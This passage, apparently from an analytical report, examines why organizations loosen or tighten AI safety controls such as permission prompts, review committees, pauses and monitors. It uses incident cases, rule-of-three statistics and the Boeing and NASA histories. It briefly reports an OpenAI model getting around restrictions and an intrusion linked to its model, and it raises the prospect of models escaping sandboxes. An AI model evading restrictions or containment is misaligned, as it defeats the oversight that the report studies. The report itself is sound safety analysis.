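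The federal memo fits this explanation well, because OMB replaced the 2024 safeguards before anyone could see how much harm they would prevent. Anthropic's study of permission prompts is an exception, because it measured their benefit and found it to be small.

Visible harm can also strengthen the case for controls. After Hugging Face announced the intrusion, everyone could see the harm, and OpenAI accepted a two-week pause in some of its training. The asymmetry therefore predicts that organizations will loosen controls in quiet periods and tighten them after public failures, which is roughly the pattern in the table.

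### More AI use than reviewers can handle

Traditional approval systems work only when requests arrive slowly enough for people to review them. According to van der Meulen and colleagues, requests to use generative AI arrive too fast for this because anyone can use it for almost any task. Rasmussen had already written in 1997 that technology changes faster than management, and that laws change more slowly still. One of FinCo's executives complained that rules designed for technologies lasting 50 years don't suit one that "transforms every 18 months".

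If requests double each year while the number of reviewers grows by 20%, each request gets 36% as much attention after two years (1.2² ÷ 2²), so a 30-minute review shrinks to about 11 minutes. Coding agents make the problem worse, since one person can run several at once. Vorwerck describes human review as the bottleneck once agents' sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

This explains why FinCo's committees and Claude Code's prompts could not continue unchanged, but not what would replace them. An organization that receives too many requests can add protection or reduce it. FinCo's staff went around the committees, Anthropic automated the approval decision, and Amazon reportedly added reviewers for its most critical systems.

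A shortage of reviewers also explains little about the labs' policies. A company releases only a few major models a year, so it has enough people to decide whether to pause one. As far as anyone has reported, CISA's exception didn't come from a shortage either, since it covered one official.

### Competitors that move first

Anthropic's and OpenAI's changes are the clearest cases because both companies named competition as a reason. A company that keeps an expensive safeguard while its rivals drop theirs may lose customers without making the industry safer.

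Barkett and colleagues describe how competition indirectly led Boeing to accept safety risks. After Airbus announced an updated plane, Boeing modified its old 737 because designing a new aircraft would have taken longer and cost more. The modified plane needed software to correct its handling. Boeing gradually gave this software more control over the aircraft and let it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019.

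The same competitive pressure did not stop OpenAI from shelving GPT-6.1 Astra weeks before its planned launch, or Anthropic from delaying its staff's use of Mythos Preview by a day for a check. The one-day delay mattered little, but shelving a product gives rivals a real advantage. Competition therefore strongly influences what labs promise in advance, but it has less effect on what they do when a specific model fails a test.

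Outside the labs, competitive pressure is usually a general fear of being slow. Brandwine told The Next Web that Amazon balances the risk of untested software against "the risk of falling behind". Courts have no competitors, which may help explain why the court cases in the table show only tightening. But courts also see the harm directly, as false citations in public filings, and that would explain the tightening equally well.

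### What a clean record can show

Several of these explanations depend on people treating a period without incidents as proof of safety. How much such a period proves can be calculated. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of a rule for complications they had never seen. If an event has not happened in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n, provided n is above 30.

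The rule gives the highest incident rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record. If each use independently has probability p of an incident, the chance of no incident in n uses is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 1,000 uses without an incident, the upper limit on the incident rate is therefore about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, 100,000 uses would produce about 300 incidents. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but an organization can't establish that from the clean record alone.

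Whether an organization records zero incidents also depends on how thoroughly it checks for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study searched for harm and for how long. If an organization notices only one incident in five, a clean record over 1,000 uses is consistent with a true rate of about 15 in 1,000, or 1,500 incidents in 100,000 uses.

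Loosening a control can also make problems harder to detect. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* (2013) describes a hypothetical hospital that is short of beds with heart monitors and moves low-risk patients to ordinary ones. None of the first 100 patients moved comes to harm. By the rule of three, the risk could still be 3%, and without monitors the staff might miss a brief disturbance that would have warned them. A developer who switches off permission prompts likewise loses some chances to see what the agent is trying to do.

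A clean record is better evidence about common harms than about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two possible harm rates, one twice the other, after 520 tests without a harmful result. If the rates are 1% and 0.5% and start out equally likely, the clean result cuts the probability of the higher one from 50% to about 7%. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, that probability falls only to about 44%. A short trial can therefore support relaxing a control on frequent minor errors, but it provides almost no evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

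The calculation also assumes that future uses resemble past ones. A new model breaks this assumption because it may fail in different ways, and people give it harder tasks and watch it less closely, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview. The old record is still some evidence about the surrounding safeguards, such as whether a sandbox contained the previous model, but a more capable model may get past them. Barkett and colleagues therefore want separate safety evidence for each more capable generation.

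A lab that replaces its models often may never build up a long record for any of them. To bring the upper limit on the incident rate down to 1 in 10,000, a lab needs 30,000 uses without an incident. If it monitors 300 uses a day and replaces the model every 60 days, it reaches only 18,000 uses, for a limit of 1 in 6,000, before the count restarts.

A published failure rate of zero can be even less informative. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined near-zero results reported by AI developers and found that they counted different things, such as repeated attempts at one task or the number of tasks in a set. A 0% reported without a total can't be checked. If the developer rounded to the nearest whole percent, it could mean four failures in 1,000.

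### Telling justified loosening from drift

The theories of drift do not imply that every control should be kept. Rasmussen observed that workers almost never follow rules to the letter, and that operators who break them are often acting sensibly given their workload. He also thought that working close to a known safety limit could be safer than keeping a wide margin that erodes unpredictably under pressure.

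Loosening a control can be right when it catches little, as permission prompts did for most of Anthropic's testers, or when it drives people to something worse, as FinCo's sign-offs for its internal chatbot may have done. The strongest reason to give up a control is a better replacement. Van der Meulen and colleagues describe a financial firm that placed a risk officer inside its data teams from the first day instead of reviewing their work later, and the teams passed a full audit with no findings. An officer who works that closely with a team may lose some independence, so the firm would still want an occasional outside check.

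The following evidence would help to distinguish such cases from drift.

| Question | Points to justified loosening | Points to drift |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm did the old control stop? | Someone measured it and found little | Nobody measured it, or measured only delays |
| What protects people now? | A replacement tested on the same harmful cases | Nothing new, or an untested promise |
| What came just before the change? | New information about safety | A deadline or a rival's release |
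| What happened to earlier warnings? | Someone investigated them | Staff reclassified them as normal |
| What would bring the control back? | A result or date set in advance | Only a serious incident |

An organization can estimate what share of harmful proposals a review committee catches by planting a few dozen test cases, whereas measuring the rate of a rare incident takes tens of thousands of uses. If the committee stops two of 20 planted proposals, its true catch rate is probably below a third (the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 32%). That would be good evidence for replacing the committee, provided the planted proposals resemble real ones.

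Barkett and colleagues suggest using timing to distinguish learning from drift. Across many revisions of a lab's policies, learning should follow new safety information, while drift should follow competitive events. The test is useful but hard to apply, because labs release models so often that almost any revision will come soon after a rival's launch. A rival's release can also be safety information, if it changes how much harm a lab's own safeguards can prevent. Researchers would need to compare revisions with periods in which rivals released models and the lab left its policies unchanged.

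Auto mode does best on these questions because Anthropic measured the prompts and tested the replacement on the same commands. The main reservation is that Anthropic also sells the product. The federal changes do poorly on the first two questions. OMB removed the separate check for worse performance by demographic group without evidence that the check caught few problems, and put nothing equivalent in its place. This was an open policy decision, not drift in Vaughan's sense, but its effect on safety is as hard to judge as the effect of drift.

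Anthropic's narrower commitment to pause is a mixed case. The company added public Risk Reports and more outside review, which may catch problems that the old policy missed. But a report doesn't stop development as a pause would, and the company gave competition as its reason for the change. CISA has published too little about its exception for anyone to apply the test.

### What prompts tightening

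Incidents prompted most of the tightening in the table, usually after people outside the organization had noticed them. Opposing lawyers found the false citations, customers could not check out on Amazon's site, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew of its part in it. OpenAI's staff had seen warnings since May, but the company did not make comparable changes until an outside company was harmed. However, OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after its own staff noticed the model getting around restrictions, and Anthropic changed Mythos Preview's training after problems in internal use.

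After an incident, organizations tend to tighten controls in ways that closely fit that incident. Judge Wingate's use of printed copies of each case addresses invented citations, and OpenAI's improved monitor recognizes behavior like that seen in July. This focus makes the controls practical but leaves other dangers unaddressed until the next failure.

A jump in capability can lead a company to tighten controls before anyone is harmed. Anthropic introduced its 24-hour check for this reason, and OpenAI decided in August to monitor every use of its Astra models with tools for the same reason. This depends on the company recognizing the jump and judging its consequences correctly. Anthropic recognized the jump with Mythos Preview but still chose a check too short to find the worst behavior.

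Outside pressure has had a more limited effect on internal use. Laws in California and New York required companies to report on their internal use but not to wait for outside approval. Pressure from customers or the public works best on things they can see, so it probably had more influence over the Times's photographs than it can have over an unreleased model.

NASA's history suggests that controls tightened after an incident may not last. After the Challenger disaster, the agency replaced the managers responsible, changed its launch reviews and hired more safety staff. But its new safety office never got the direct authority that investigators had recommended, and local safety teams still depended on the activities they oversaw for funding. Budget cuts later reduced the safety staff again, and a growing number of successful flights made the cuts look reasonable. In 2003, NASA lost the shuttle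 Columbia and its crew of seven after foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the shuttle. As with Challenger, NASA had learned to accept the kind of damage that caused the loss.

Vaughan blames this partly on forgetfulness and partly on the White House and Congress, which kept demanding more flights for less money. OpenAI's new monitoring faces a similar risk of being cut back, because in a year without an intrusion its computing cost will be easier to see than its benefit. OpenAI already runs simulated attacks, which could show managers what share of attacks the monitoring catches, so they can weigh that against the cost.
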